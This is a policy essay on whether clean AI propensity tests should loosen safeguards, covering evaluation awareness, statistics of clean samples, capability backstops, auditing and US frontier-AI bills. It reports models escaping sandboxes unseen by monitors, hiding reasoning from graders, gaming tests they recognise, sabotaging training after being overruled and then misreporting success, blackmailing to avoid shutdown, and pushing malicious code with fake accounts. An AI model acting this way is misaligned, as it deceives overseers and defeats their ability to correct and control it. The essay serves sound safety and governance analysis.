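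Mythos 5.2 is also better at escaping when it tries. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the results for a pre-release version running without its safeguards. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts it carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with below 15% for previously tested models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, so its disposition prevented many escapes it was capable of.

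### The case for a discount

Dangerous skills are often the same as useful ones. Much of what a coding agent needs to repair a broken permissions system would also help it get past a working one, so a company that trained those skills away would lose the repairs too. Anthropic kept such skills in its model and restricted who could use them. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

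Training can change a model's disposition with much less loss of general performance. Huang's team achieved a modest improvement this way with almost no loss on general benchmarks. The fall in Anthropic's sandbox tests, from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for the more capable Mythos 5.2, is far larger. If developers can improve behaviour this much, a rule that ignores behaviour makes no use of the best tool they have.

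People are routinely allowed to have dangerous skills if they behave well. Hospitals accept that anaesthetists know which doses kill. They check an anaesthetist's training, watch the first operations closely, and then supervise less as the anaesthetist builds a good record.

Full safeguards are also expensive. Suppose the software company's coding agent causes $500 of damage in one task out of 5,000, an average of 10 cents per task. If having someone check every command costs $1 per task, the company loses 90 cents per task by checking, even if the checks prevent all the damage.

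I think this case is strong for ordinary work, but the comparison with people needs care. An anaesthetist's record comes from years of real operations, while a new model's record comes mostly from tests and is more like an exam result. A would-be burglar can pass a locksmith's exam by behaving well for an afternoon. Society tolerates this risk partly because one dishonest locksmith can rob a limited number of houses, whereas a company can run one model on millions of tasks.

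Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, object to such comparisons more generally. They reject Anthropic's comparison of the model to a mountain guide because clients choose to hire a guide and can stay off the mountain. They instead compare people who depend on AI to passengers on a plane, with the AI as the engine and partly the plane itself. Passengers would want to know how the engine fails, and its good record on easy flights would only partly reassure them.

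### When the model recognises the test

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a harmful disposition. Its test detects 80% of harmful models and passes every harmless one. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are harmful, and 20 of these pass along with the 900 harmless ones. A model that passes therefore has a 20 in 920 chance of being harmful, or about 2%.

Now suppose that a harmful model recognises the test 90% of the time and behaves well whenever it does. Only 10 of the 100 harmful models fail to recognise the test, and it catches 8 of them. The other 92 pass, so the chance that a passing model is harmful is 92 in 992, or about 9%. The developer learns almost nothing from a clean result in this case, even though it looks the same as in the first.

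| Chance that a harmful model recognises the test | Chance that a passing model is harmful |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% |
| 25% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 6.3% |
| 75% | 8.2% |
| 90% | 9.3% |

Further tests help only if the model sometimes fails to recognise them. If the model recognises each test independently, ten clean tests lower the 9.3% to 4.6%. But if a model that recognises one test recognises all of them, the figure never falls below 9.1%, however many tests the developer runs.

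This problem is called evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which the pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, found that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen from near zero to close to American levels within months, according to Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026).

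We can't put the 96% straight into the table, because a model may consider whether it is in a test and dismiss the idea, or conclude that it is being tested and behave as it would anyway. Anthropic trains its models to behave the same way even when they think they are being tested. To set the discount, we need to know how often awareness of a test makes a harmful model behave better than it otherwise would.

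Some direct evidence suggests that models behave better when they think they are being tested. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research reported the counterintuitive result that removing evaluation awareness increases covert harmful behaviour and adding it has the opposite effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that added one line to the start of a prompt, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, a tester whose environment was this clearly a test would see only about a fifth of Fable 5.2's usual cheating.

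Counting the transcripts in which a model mentions a test won't solve the problem. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time when AISI tested it, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model identified evaluations less often (72%) but disclosed its awareness more often (11% of interactions).

Anthropic therefore also examines the model's internals. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that investigators with interpretability tools linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5's. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the behaviour, or in which direction.

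By a rough calculation, awareness alone could explain the fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox only if it suppressed about 92% of the misconduct that would otherwise have occurred. If it suppressed 43%, Mythos 5.2's rate without awareness would be about 5.4%, still far below 39%. Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% in the same sandbox while voicing suspicion less often. Training therefore probably explains most of the improvement.

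But the 43% comes from a different set of tests, and models' awareness of being tested may be concentrated in the scenarios that matter most. Verma and Tkeshelashvili note that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, privately considered that it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural suite. The share was much higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy.

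AISI and Anthropic have disagreed about how to interpret good behaviour in tests. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Mythos 5 mistook a real developer's software project for a target. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to press for the code's approval. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Newer models took such actions far less often in follow-up experiments. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised that they were being evaluated.

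Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A model that reaches convenient conclusions about what is real may do so in ordinary work too. The paper therefore recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. A failed test should count against a model much more heavily than a passed test counts in its favour.

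### What can change after the test

Propensity tests show how one version of a model behaves in circumstances the testers chose. Someone who steals the weights can retrain the model to behave differently, so good behaviour in tests does not justify weaker protection of the weights.

An unaltered model can also behave differently when it joins work already in progress. Verma and Tkeshelashvili report that Mythos Preview didn't start sabotage on its own in AISI's tests. When testers placed it partway through a sabotage attempt, with the earlier reasoning and actions in the record, it continued at twice the rate of its predecessors, and mostly did so covertly. The software company could accidentally create a similar situation if its coding agent took over a session from another agent that had begun deleting backups.

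Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched for circumstances that bring out such behaviour. They invented workplaces, ran frontier models in them as agents, and kept the scenarios that produced clear failures. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has objected on welfare grounds to how an AI company is training a model, and the project lead has overruled it and restricted its posting rights. In the run described most fully, Gemini planted a file of zeros that the training program would load instead of the approved data, so the training finished normally but had no effect. Gemini then reported a routine success and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked pointed questions.

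Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once, and the other ten models never did. Several of those ten still interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 in seven.

In another scenario, GPT-5.5 worked as an assistant on the laptop of a founder who was closing a company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. In one run, it sent investors a misleading figure and, when asked, removed the payment from the records. In another, it recognised the problem and refused to send the notice, and in a third, it warned the investors without telling the founder. Because the same model behaved so differently in the same basic scenario, a regulator would have trouble summarising its disposition in one number.

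These are simulations, and Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by them. They tuned the sabotage scenario mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so another model's low rate may only mean that nobody has found a version that would lead it to sabotage. Passing a scenario built around a different model is therefore weak evidence of a good disposition and weak grounds for a discount, although failing one would be informative.

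An agent's circumstances also include other agents. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of 100 Google DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, which turned an unproven conjecture into a trivial truth that the checker accepted. The system automatically saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents looked for good techniques and found the fraudulent ones. The group had soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. A developer that tested each agent alone, without the shared library, could not have seen the cheat spread.

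The Cooperative AI Foundation doubts that such spread always comes from agents influencing one another. Its *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* analyses a swarm of OpenAI agents that shared exploits on a message board, and suggests that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, tests of single agents might have detected that inclination. The DeepMind case is harder to explain this way, because agents there came across the fraudulent proofs while looking for good techniques.

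### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a model passes 3,000 trials without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)^3,000. This chance is 5% when p is about 1 in 1,000. Any higher rate would make the clean result less likely than that, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The general rule for n clean trials is:

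Upper limit on p ≈ 3 / n

| Clean trials | Highest rate not ruled out, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% (the exact figure, since the rule is poor for small samples) |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The ten models that showed no hidden sabotage in Lynch's study had only 20 runs each, so the true sabotage rate of each could be as high as 14% in that scenario. With 3,000 clean trials, the upper limit falls to 1 in 1,000, which still allows about 1,000 failures in a million tasks.

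The limit also assumes that every trial could have revealed the behaviour. If the model recognises nine out of ten trials as tests and behaves well in those, only about 300 of the 3,000 trials count, and the limit rises to 1 in 100. Graders also miss failures. When AISI measured cheating in its own evaluations, it treated the detected rates as lower bounds because its monitor might have missed some cases. If the grader also catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 1 in 50.

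The true rate may be far below the upper limit. A developer may have good reasons to believe it is, such as a careful training process or a clean record for similar models. But it would be relying on those reasons rather than on the tests, since 3,000 clean trials are about equally likely whether the rate is one in a million or one in a billion.

### Rewarding the measurement

A measure of behaviour becomes less reliable once someone rewards a model or its developer for scoring well on it. In training, the model's reward depends on a grader's verdict, so the model can gain by looking good to the grader. Hobbhahn reports that models reason about what the grader will reward and, during tests, search for files with names like "grader.py". Verma and Tkeshelashvili describe a training episode in which Mythos Preview reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from a grader but left that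 reasoning out of its written scratchpad, so reading the scratchpad would not have revealed it.

A propensity discount would create the same kind of pressure on developers. If a clean score means lighter safeguards, a developer has a commercial reason to train until the score is clean, even without any dishonest intent. The training might produce the same clean score by making the model better behaved in general, by making it better behaved only in situations like the test, or by teaching it to hide the behaviour.

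Some evidence suggests that the improvements are partly narrow. Lynch's team found models blackmailing users to avoid shutdown. Anthropic later reported substantial progress on those tests, but a new search in new scenarios found other failures. In peralice's experiments, Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most environments of a benchmark designed to tempt it, and its overall cheating rate averaged about 10%, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But in some runs that the grader had marked as cheating, the model had misreported the numbers in its own code so convincingly that peralice at first blamed the grader. It also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task. peralice tentatively concluded that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and that the large improvement applies only to certain environments that the model can distinguish from others.

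A developer can reduce this problem by keeping some tests out of training, and a regulator can do so by having an outside body write new ones. This protection weakens if the developer keeps adjusting the model until it passes, because the hidden tests gradually become training targets as well.

### How much better evidence restores

Making tests more realistic is the most direct way to address evaluation awareness. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) points out that tool responses and data that don't fit together can reveal a test. Testers can therefore build scenarios from real work records. In the earlier example, cutting the recognition rate from 90% to 50% would lower the chance that a passing model is harmful from 9.3% to 6.3%. This helps, but the test regains most of its original value only when recognition is rare.

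Realistic tests also carry risks. AISI's hacking tests included a working internet connection, which let Mythos 5 approach an outside developer. AISI no longer provides internet access by default in these tests. Testers can simulate office work closely and safely, but it is much harder to give a model a convincing opportunity to seize control of a data centre without giving it a real one.

Researchers can try to get round this by using interpretability methods to suppress the model's sense of being in a test, without changing the test itself. Apollo Research (2026) mentions that testers steered Mythos Preview's internal activity in alignment evaluations, and argues that outside evaluators need this kind of access too. If steering cut recognition from 90% to 45%, the 9.3% would fall to 5.9%. Running every scenario with and without steering would also supply the estimate that cheema found missing.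 A clean result with awareness suppressed deserves considerably more credit than one without suppression, provided the steering hasn't also disrupted the behaviour under test.

For now, these methods seem to work fairly well. Jordan Taylor, a researcher at AISI, gives the personal view that testers can usually catch models that deliberately do bad things, and can usually find hidden goals that researchers have planted if the model is aware of them. Taylor doesn't expect the task to stay this easy as models improve. A goal that arose by accident might also be harder to find than a planted one.

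Monitoring real use does the most to solve the problem of small samples. Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5.1 reports certain kinds of misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, all of it aimed at finishing the user's task. A laboratory test could not easily measure a rate that low. Such misbehaviour is rare, but a rate just below 0.01% would still mean nearly 100 cases per million completions.

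The choice of sample matters here as much as its size. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from hacking evaluations in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. The search found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems, or about one in 47,000. A fourth case turned up in a set of transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe, a rate of about one in 120 million. This rate is so much lower mainly because most of those transcripts gave the model no similar opportunity. A regulator who wanted to know how Claude behaves with unexpected internet access should use the rate from the hacking evaluations.

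Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. 凤凰网 reports that, without writing out its reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes. The best previously tested model could solve problems that would take about six minutes. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. But monitoring can't justify the first day of access, because it has produced no record yet, and it offers little reassurance when the first case of misbehaviour would itself be a catastrophe.

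Unlike the other three, training histories don't depend on how the model behaves when someone is watching. A developer can examine what it rewarded and whether the model learned to cheat. Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* followed up an Anthropic finding that models which learn in training to earn rewards by cheating at a task, known as reward hacking, can then misbehave on unrelated tasks. A record full of successful cheating is therefore a warning that the model may misbehave in other ways too.

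In the Bayesian example, a good training history lowers the starting figure of 10%. If it halved that to 5%, the chance that a passing model is harmful would fall from 9.3% to 4.6%, even with a test that the model recognises nine times out of ten. Halving the recognition rate would reduce the chance by less. But it is hard to know whether a history deserves that much weight, because nobody can yet infer a model's dispositions from its training data. In Anthropic's August report, the argument from the training process alone supports only the claim that widespread hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". To reach "very unlikely", the company adds experience with earlier models, experiments in deliberately bad training, and the alignment assessment. Two of those additions could fail together if its models had learned to recognise tests and conceal their aims.

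### Ordinary harm and catastrophe

Suppose the coding agent passes 3,000 realistic trials in which it could have deleted backups, and the company keeps an offline copy, so a deletion costs $500. If the agent deletes backups at the upper limit of 1 in 1,000 tasks, the expected loss is 50 cents per task. If checking every command costs $1 per task, the company can reasonably stop checking, even if the model recognised some of the tests. It can monitor the agent's real work, where a few deletions would be affordable and would soon show up in the record, and bring the checks back if the rate turns out to be higher.

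Now suppose the possible harm is a $10 billion disaster. The same 3,000 clean trials leave an upper limit of $10 million in expected harm per task. To bring that down to 50 cents, the developer would have to show that the rate is below one in 20 billion, which would take about 60 billion clean, realistic trials. Better tests can't make up that difference, so the developer would need other evidence, such as proof that the model lacks the ability or access to cause the harm, or that safeguards would work even if its disposition is bad.

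The Bayesian example supports the same conclusion. Even when the model never recognises the test, a clean result only reduces the chance of a harmful disposition from 10% to 2%. A company could accept a 2% chance that its agent is careless with recoverable files. But that chance is far too high to justify removing safeguards from a very capable and widely used model that might be inclined towards something irreversible, and with evaluation awareness the figure may be closer to 9%.

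Propensity evidence still has some uses for catastrophic risk. It can rule a model out, help a developer choose between two equally capable models, or support a wider argument. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2's misalignment risk is "low". Anthropic's case for that rating has never rested on good behaviour alone. It also relies on its models' limited ability to act covertly. In AISI's sandbox tests, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it made, which suggests that this part of the case is getting weaker while the behavioural results improve.

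## Rules that limit the credit given for good behaviour

A regulator can decide how much credit to give a clean propensity test before any developer has a finished model and a commercial reason to argue about it. Some company policies already contain rules for this. Other rules are only inferences from findings that a clean test is weak evidence of good behaviour.

### Safeguards that no test result can remove

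A capability backstop is a requirement that applies at a given capability level, regardless of the propensity findings. For example, once a coding agent gets past backup protections in half of its trials, a law could require every company using it to keep an offline copy of the company's data and monitor the agent's commands. Both requirements would still apply if the agent then behaved perfectly in a million tests.

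Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies such a rule to chemical and biological weapons. Once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make these weapons, the company promises to maintain protections that include automatic screening and rewards for people who find ways round it. The policy makes no exception for a well-behaved model. This is easy to accept for misuse, because a person supplies the intent. For misaligned systems, the policy allows evidence about propensity as part of the developer's case and sets no safeguard that applies regardless of propensity.

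*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would require safeguards against loss of control as well. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI, as they already do for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle pathogens. A laboratory working with a deadly virus needs containment no matter how careful its staff are. For the AI levels to work as backstops, the agencies would have to assign them by capability alone.

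A backstop mostly burdens well-behaved models. In the invented population of 1,000 models, the capability test flagged 260, of which only 9 were both able and inclined to cause harm. A backstop would apply its safeguards to the other 251 too, so the safeguards should be ones that those models' users can tolerate, such as offline copies.

A developer can evade a backstop by keeping its model's measured capability just below the threshold, or by arguing about what the threshold means. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reports the criticism that observers could reasonably disagree about phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance". Pistillo wants standards bodies to define "precursory capabilities", the components of a dangerous ability. For the coding agent, these might be finding the backups, obtaining a password and falsifying a log. A threshold on these components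 would be harder to dispute, and the agent would reach it earlier.

### Treating bad and good findings differently

Under a one-way rule, bad findings tighten safeguards, but good findings never loosen them. The case for it is an inference from evidence on evaluation awareness. Anthropic makes a partly similar promise on chemical and biological weapons, saying its protections will stay "equally or more robust" over time.

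The earlier Bayesian example, in which a harmful model recognises the test 90% of the time, shows why passes and failures should be treated differently. If the test also wrongly fails 1% of harmless models, a failure raises the chance that the model is harmful from 10% to 47%, while a pass lowers it only to about 9%.

But more tests produce more false alarms. If each test has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10% with ten independent tests and 63% with 100. A developer should therefore be able to overturn a finding by showing that the test was faulty. It would also have little reason to fix the behaviour if the added safeguards were permanent, so it should be able to remove them after the fix, but not the safeguards in the backstop.

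Under a one-way rule, test results can only count against the developer, so the easiest way to evade the rule is to run fewer tests. The rule therefore needs to require a minimum set of tests. A developer could also retrain a model slightly and rename it, so bad findings should apply to any model derived from the original until someone shows that the behaviour has gone.

A related rule treats an inconclusive result as a crossing. OpenAI has done this for capability, and Anthropic's earlier policy required it. Extending it to propensity is again an inference. Suppose a red line allows at most one unprompted deletion attempt per 1,000 tasks, and the regulator wants 95% confidence. The developer needs about 3,000 trials with no attempts, excluding any that the model recognises as tests. If only 1,000 trials qualify, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, so the model counts as having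 crossed the propensity cut-off.

This rule becomes harder to satisfy as models get better at recognising tests. If no test can establish a model's propensity, every model with the relevant capability crosses the red line, which becomes a capability threshold. A developer could evade the rule by running many tests and reporting only the conclusive ones. Regulators could prevent this by requiring developers to register each test before running it, as medical researchers do with clinical trials.

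### Evidence that has to grow and be renewed

Anthropic already recommends requiring stronger evidence as models become more dangerous. Pistillo proposes that developers write safety cases at successive milestones and choose safeguards according to what each case shows and how much confidence it deserves. This approach gives good behaviour more credit than a strict backstop would, because a convincing case that a model is disposed to behave well could justify lighter safeguards.

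A rising standard for the coding agent might look like this.

| What the agent can do | Evidence required before use |
|---|---|
| It fails nearly every attempt to get past the backup protections. | A record of those failures |
| It often succeeds, but the company can restore the data. | 3,000 clean, realistic trials, followed by monitoring in use |
| It often succeeds and can destroy the offline copies too. | All of the above, plus tests in which the safeguards hold when the agent is told to attack them |

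The last requirement matters most, because it doesn't depend on the agent's disposition. It may also be impossible to meet, and the rule would then be a ban until someone builds better safeguards.

A vague standard is easy to evade. Anthropic asks developers for a "strong argument" and concedes that they may have very different views of good risk assessment. Pistillo quotes a helpful UK government recommendation to define thresholds through "specific, testable observations" so that people with the same information reach the same answer.

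Evidence also goes out of date, so an assessment should expire. Between its regular risk reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Giving an old model an administrator's password might not trigger this analysis, even though this gives the model opportunities that the tests never covered. It would be sensible to let a propensity finding lapse after any retraining or significant increase in access, since either can change how a model behaves.

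If credit expires often, useful repairs could be delayed. When reassessment takes two weeks and the developer updates its model every month, testing takes up about half the time before the next update. Some developers would then put off fixing faults, so urgent repairs need temporary approval. Developers could also avoid reassessment by keeping each change too small to trigger it. Ten successive 20% increases in the number of servers an agent can reach multiply that number by about six, so the rule should measure the total change since the last full assessment.

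### Who runs the tests

All of these rules are easier to evade if the developer assesses its own models. In a September letter to the US Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other organisations asked for compulsory, independent audits. They also asked for more examination of models before companies use them internally, as well as before release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

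An auditor hired by the developer may still depend on it. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers should not be teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on working with Anthropic and similar companies. A developer could also hire several testers and report only the most favourable result. If three testers each have an independent 50% chance of missing a harmful propensity, there is an 88% chance that at least one will pass the model. A regulator can prevent this by assigning the tester or by requiring the developer to publish every result.

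Independent testing requires skilled people and access to commercial secrets. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government-run testing could be faster and more independent than creating a private industry of assessors. Neither option solves evaluation awareness, since a model may recognise an outsider's test as easily as the developer's own.

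### Limiting access without settling disposition

Stix and colleagues avoid most of these difficulties in *The Loss of Control Playbook* by focusing on three things that people can control directly.

- **Deployment context** is the intended use of an AI system and the environment in which it runs. Organisations should decide whether the context is high-stakes, as in critical infrastructure, military use or AI research, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems.
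- **Affordances** are the resources and opportunities that let the system affect the world. Organisations should ask whether the task needs each one, and consider every action it could make possible.
- **Permissions** are the authorisations to use those affordances. A system should have the fewest that its task requires.

For the coding agent, a network connection to the backup server is an affordance, and the right to delete files there is a permission. An agent that only fixes website bugs needs neither.

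The playbook also divides loss of control by its severity and how hard it is to contain. "Deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, and "strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. A few deleted backups would be a deviation, and an organisation could reasonably accept that risk in exchange for a more useful agent.

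Restricting access gives weaker protection against stronger models. If the company removes the agent's right to delete backups, a weak agent might still break in once in 100,000 attempts and a very strong one once in five. Stix and colleagues also expect economic and strategic pressure to lead to AI systems getting more access in riskier settings. They predict that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause loss of control once something goes wrong. They recommend preparing for this with emergency plans, strict monitoring and rules on which deployments are acceptable.

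Huang and colleagues, by contrast, argue in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* that governance should concentrate on motive and monitoring, which developers can improve with less loss of usefulness. They would keep capability limits for cases where lighter measures "demonstrably fall short".

Huang and colleagues' own results show how hard that condition is to apply. Even with extra training and a better-informed monitor, the model they tried to improve failed in 22% of the simulated emergencies. Whether those measures "demonstrably" fall short depends on a standard that they don't set. It is reasonable to try lighter measures first when the harm is recoverable, but when the harm would be catastrophic, those measures might be shown to fall short only once the catastrophe happens.

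The two positions are compatible if the backstop regulates safeguards rather than the model's abilities. Restricted permissions and monitoring are the kind of lighter measures that Huang and colleagues prefer. A backstop would make them compulsory at a certain capability level, and a regulator could reserve limits on capability for models that the safeguards can't contain.

### One model from first test to incident

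The following invented case compares three designs. The both-conditions line uses the earlier cut-offs of success in half of the instructed trials and one unprompted attempt per 1,000 ordinary tasks. The backstop requires customers to keep offline copies and run a monitor that stops nine attempts in ten. Once the model has permission to delete files, it tries to delete backups in one task out of 20,000.

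| Date | Event | Both-conditions line | Assessment duty | Assessment duty with a backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1 | The model gets past backup protections in 60% of trials. | No restriction, because only the capability condition is met | The developer must assess propensity. | The developer must assess propensity and prepare the safeguards. |
| March 1 | The model passes 3,000 propensity trials. | Not crossed | The developer reports the result. | The developer reports the result, and the safeguards still apply. |
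| April 1 | The developer releases the model without deletion rights. It does 10,000 tasks a day. | Ordinary release | Ordinary release | Release with offline copies and monitoring |
| June 1 | The developer adds deletion rights. | No new requirement | A new assessment, if the old one expires when access widens | The same, with the safeguards still in place |
| June 21 | Without a monitor, customers notice about ten deletions. | Still not crossed | A new report, after which the developer decides what to do | The monitor has probably raised an alarm by about June 3. |

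The clean result in March does not suggest that the test was careless, because a model with this attempt rate has an 86% chance of passing 3,000 trials even if it never recognises that it is being tested. Repeating the trials on June 1 would probably have produced another clean result, so an expiry rule alone would not have prevented the deletions.

Under the both-conditions line, the model could stay in service after the incident, because ten deletions in 200,000 tasks is one in 20,000, a twentieth of the rate the line allows. To prevent this, the line would have to count a single confirmed deletion as enough, whatever the rate.

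With the backstop, the monitor would raise its first alarm after a little over two days on average. The expected number of successful deletions before that alarm is about 0.1, compared with ten by June 21 without the backstop. Customers could restore the data from their copies. A one-way rule would then require the developer to withdraw deletion rights until it had fixed the behaviour.

Whether monitoring is worth the money depends on how severe the harm would be. If monitoring costs two cents per task, it costs $16,200 between April 1 and June 21. That is more than the $5,000 that ten deletions would cost at $500 each, but far less than the $20 million they would cost at $2 million each. If the first successful attempt could cause an irreversible disaster, a monitor that misses one attempt in ten isn't good enough, and the developer should not grant the access.

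### Whether backstops discourage good behaviour

If developers must keep the safeguards whatever propensity research finds, they may see little reason to pay for it. They might spend the money on capability instead, and regulators would then learn less about how models behave. A strict backstop could also keep a useful system off the market even if the system lacks the harmful propensity that the rule guards against.

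Developers can still benefit from good findings. A regulator could review a model faster if the developer has thorough evidence about its propensities. Cutting a review from 60 days to 20 is worth $40 million for a product that would earn $1 million a day. Good findings could also justify wider use where the stakes are low. The software company could stop checking every command the agent runs in easily restored folders, while still keeping it away from the offline backups.

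Rewards this large would also tempt developers to train their models to pass the test. It would be safer to base the faster review on the quality of the investigation, including any problems it found, than on a clean score. Developers have other reasons to do the research. An assessment duty would make some of it compulsory, and finding a bad habit before release is cheaper than finding it after a customer has suffered losses.

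The risk of blocking useful systems is more serious where a backstop requires a safeguard that nobody knows how to build. Regulators can reduce this risk by requiring the least restrictive measures that would contain the harm, and by allowing exceptions that don't depend on the model's disposition. Anthropic, for example, lets some trusted users bypass its automatic screening. They could also relax the backstop itself if testing methods improve enough, but should base that decision on evidence about the methods, such as how reliably testers find harmful habits that researchers have planted in models, rather than on one model's good results.

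### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. Their comparison lists no provision that limits how far a clean result on a propensity test can loosen safeguards, but each bill has provisions that could support such a limit.

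The SAFE AI Act comes closest to having a capability backstop. Its sponsors published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft soon after. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and government evaluators inside the companies would test each model before internal or external use. The federal testing centre CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". CAISI could impose these requirements even on a model that had passed every propensity test, but the bill would not require it to, so a future official could decide that good behaviour made them unnecessary.

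The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so a developer that relied on a misleadingly clean test result could still have to pay for the damage. According to Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the government could use emergency powers to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Those powers would be available almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start.

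Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator refused approval whenever the evidence was unclear, it would in effect treat an inconclusive result as a crossing of the red line. Independent organisations would do the testing. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had already called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions.

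The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a commentary on an early draft, points out that the draft required an assessment, but a developer whose audit went badly could still release the model, though it would face disclosure and penalties. The July version, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), varied its requirements with the size of the developer, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

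The U.S. House of Representatives' 2026 text of *The FRONTIER Act* defined catastrophic risk partly by what a model does, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary, reports that developers' incident reports would cover a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, except in tests designed to elicit it. The bill also required a yearly check that auditors were still independent of the companies they audit.

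Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed in August to add language on containing models to the act after the Hugging Face break-in. A containment requirement would be a backstop if it applied to every sufficiently capable model, however well the model had behaved. The revised bill relies on independent testers and lets the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.
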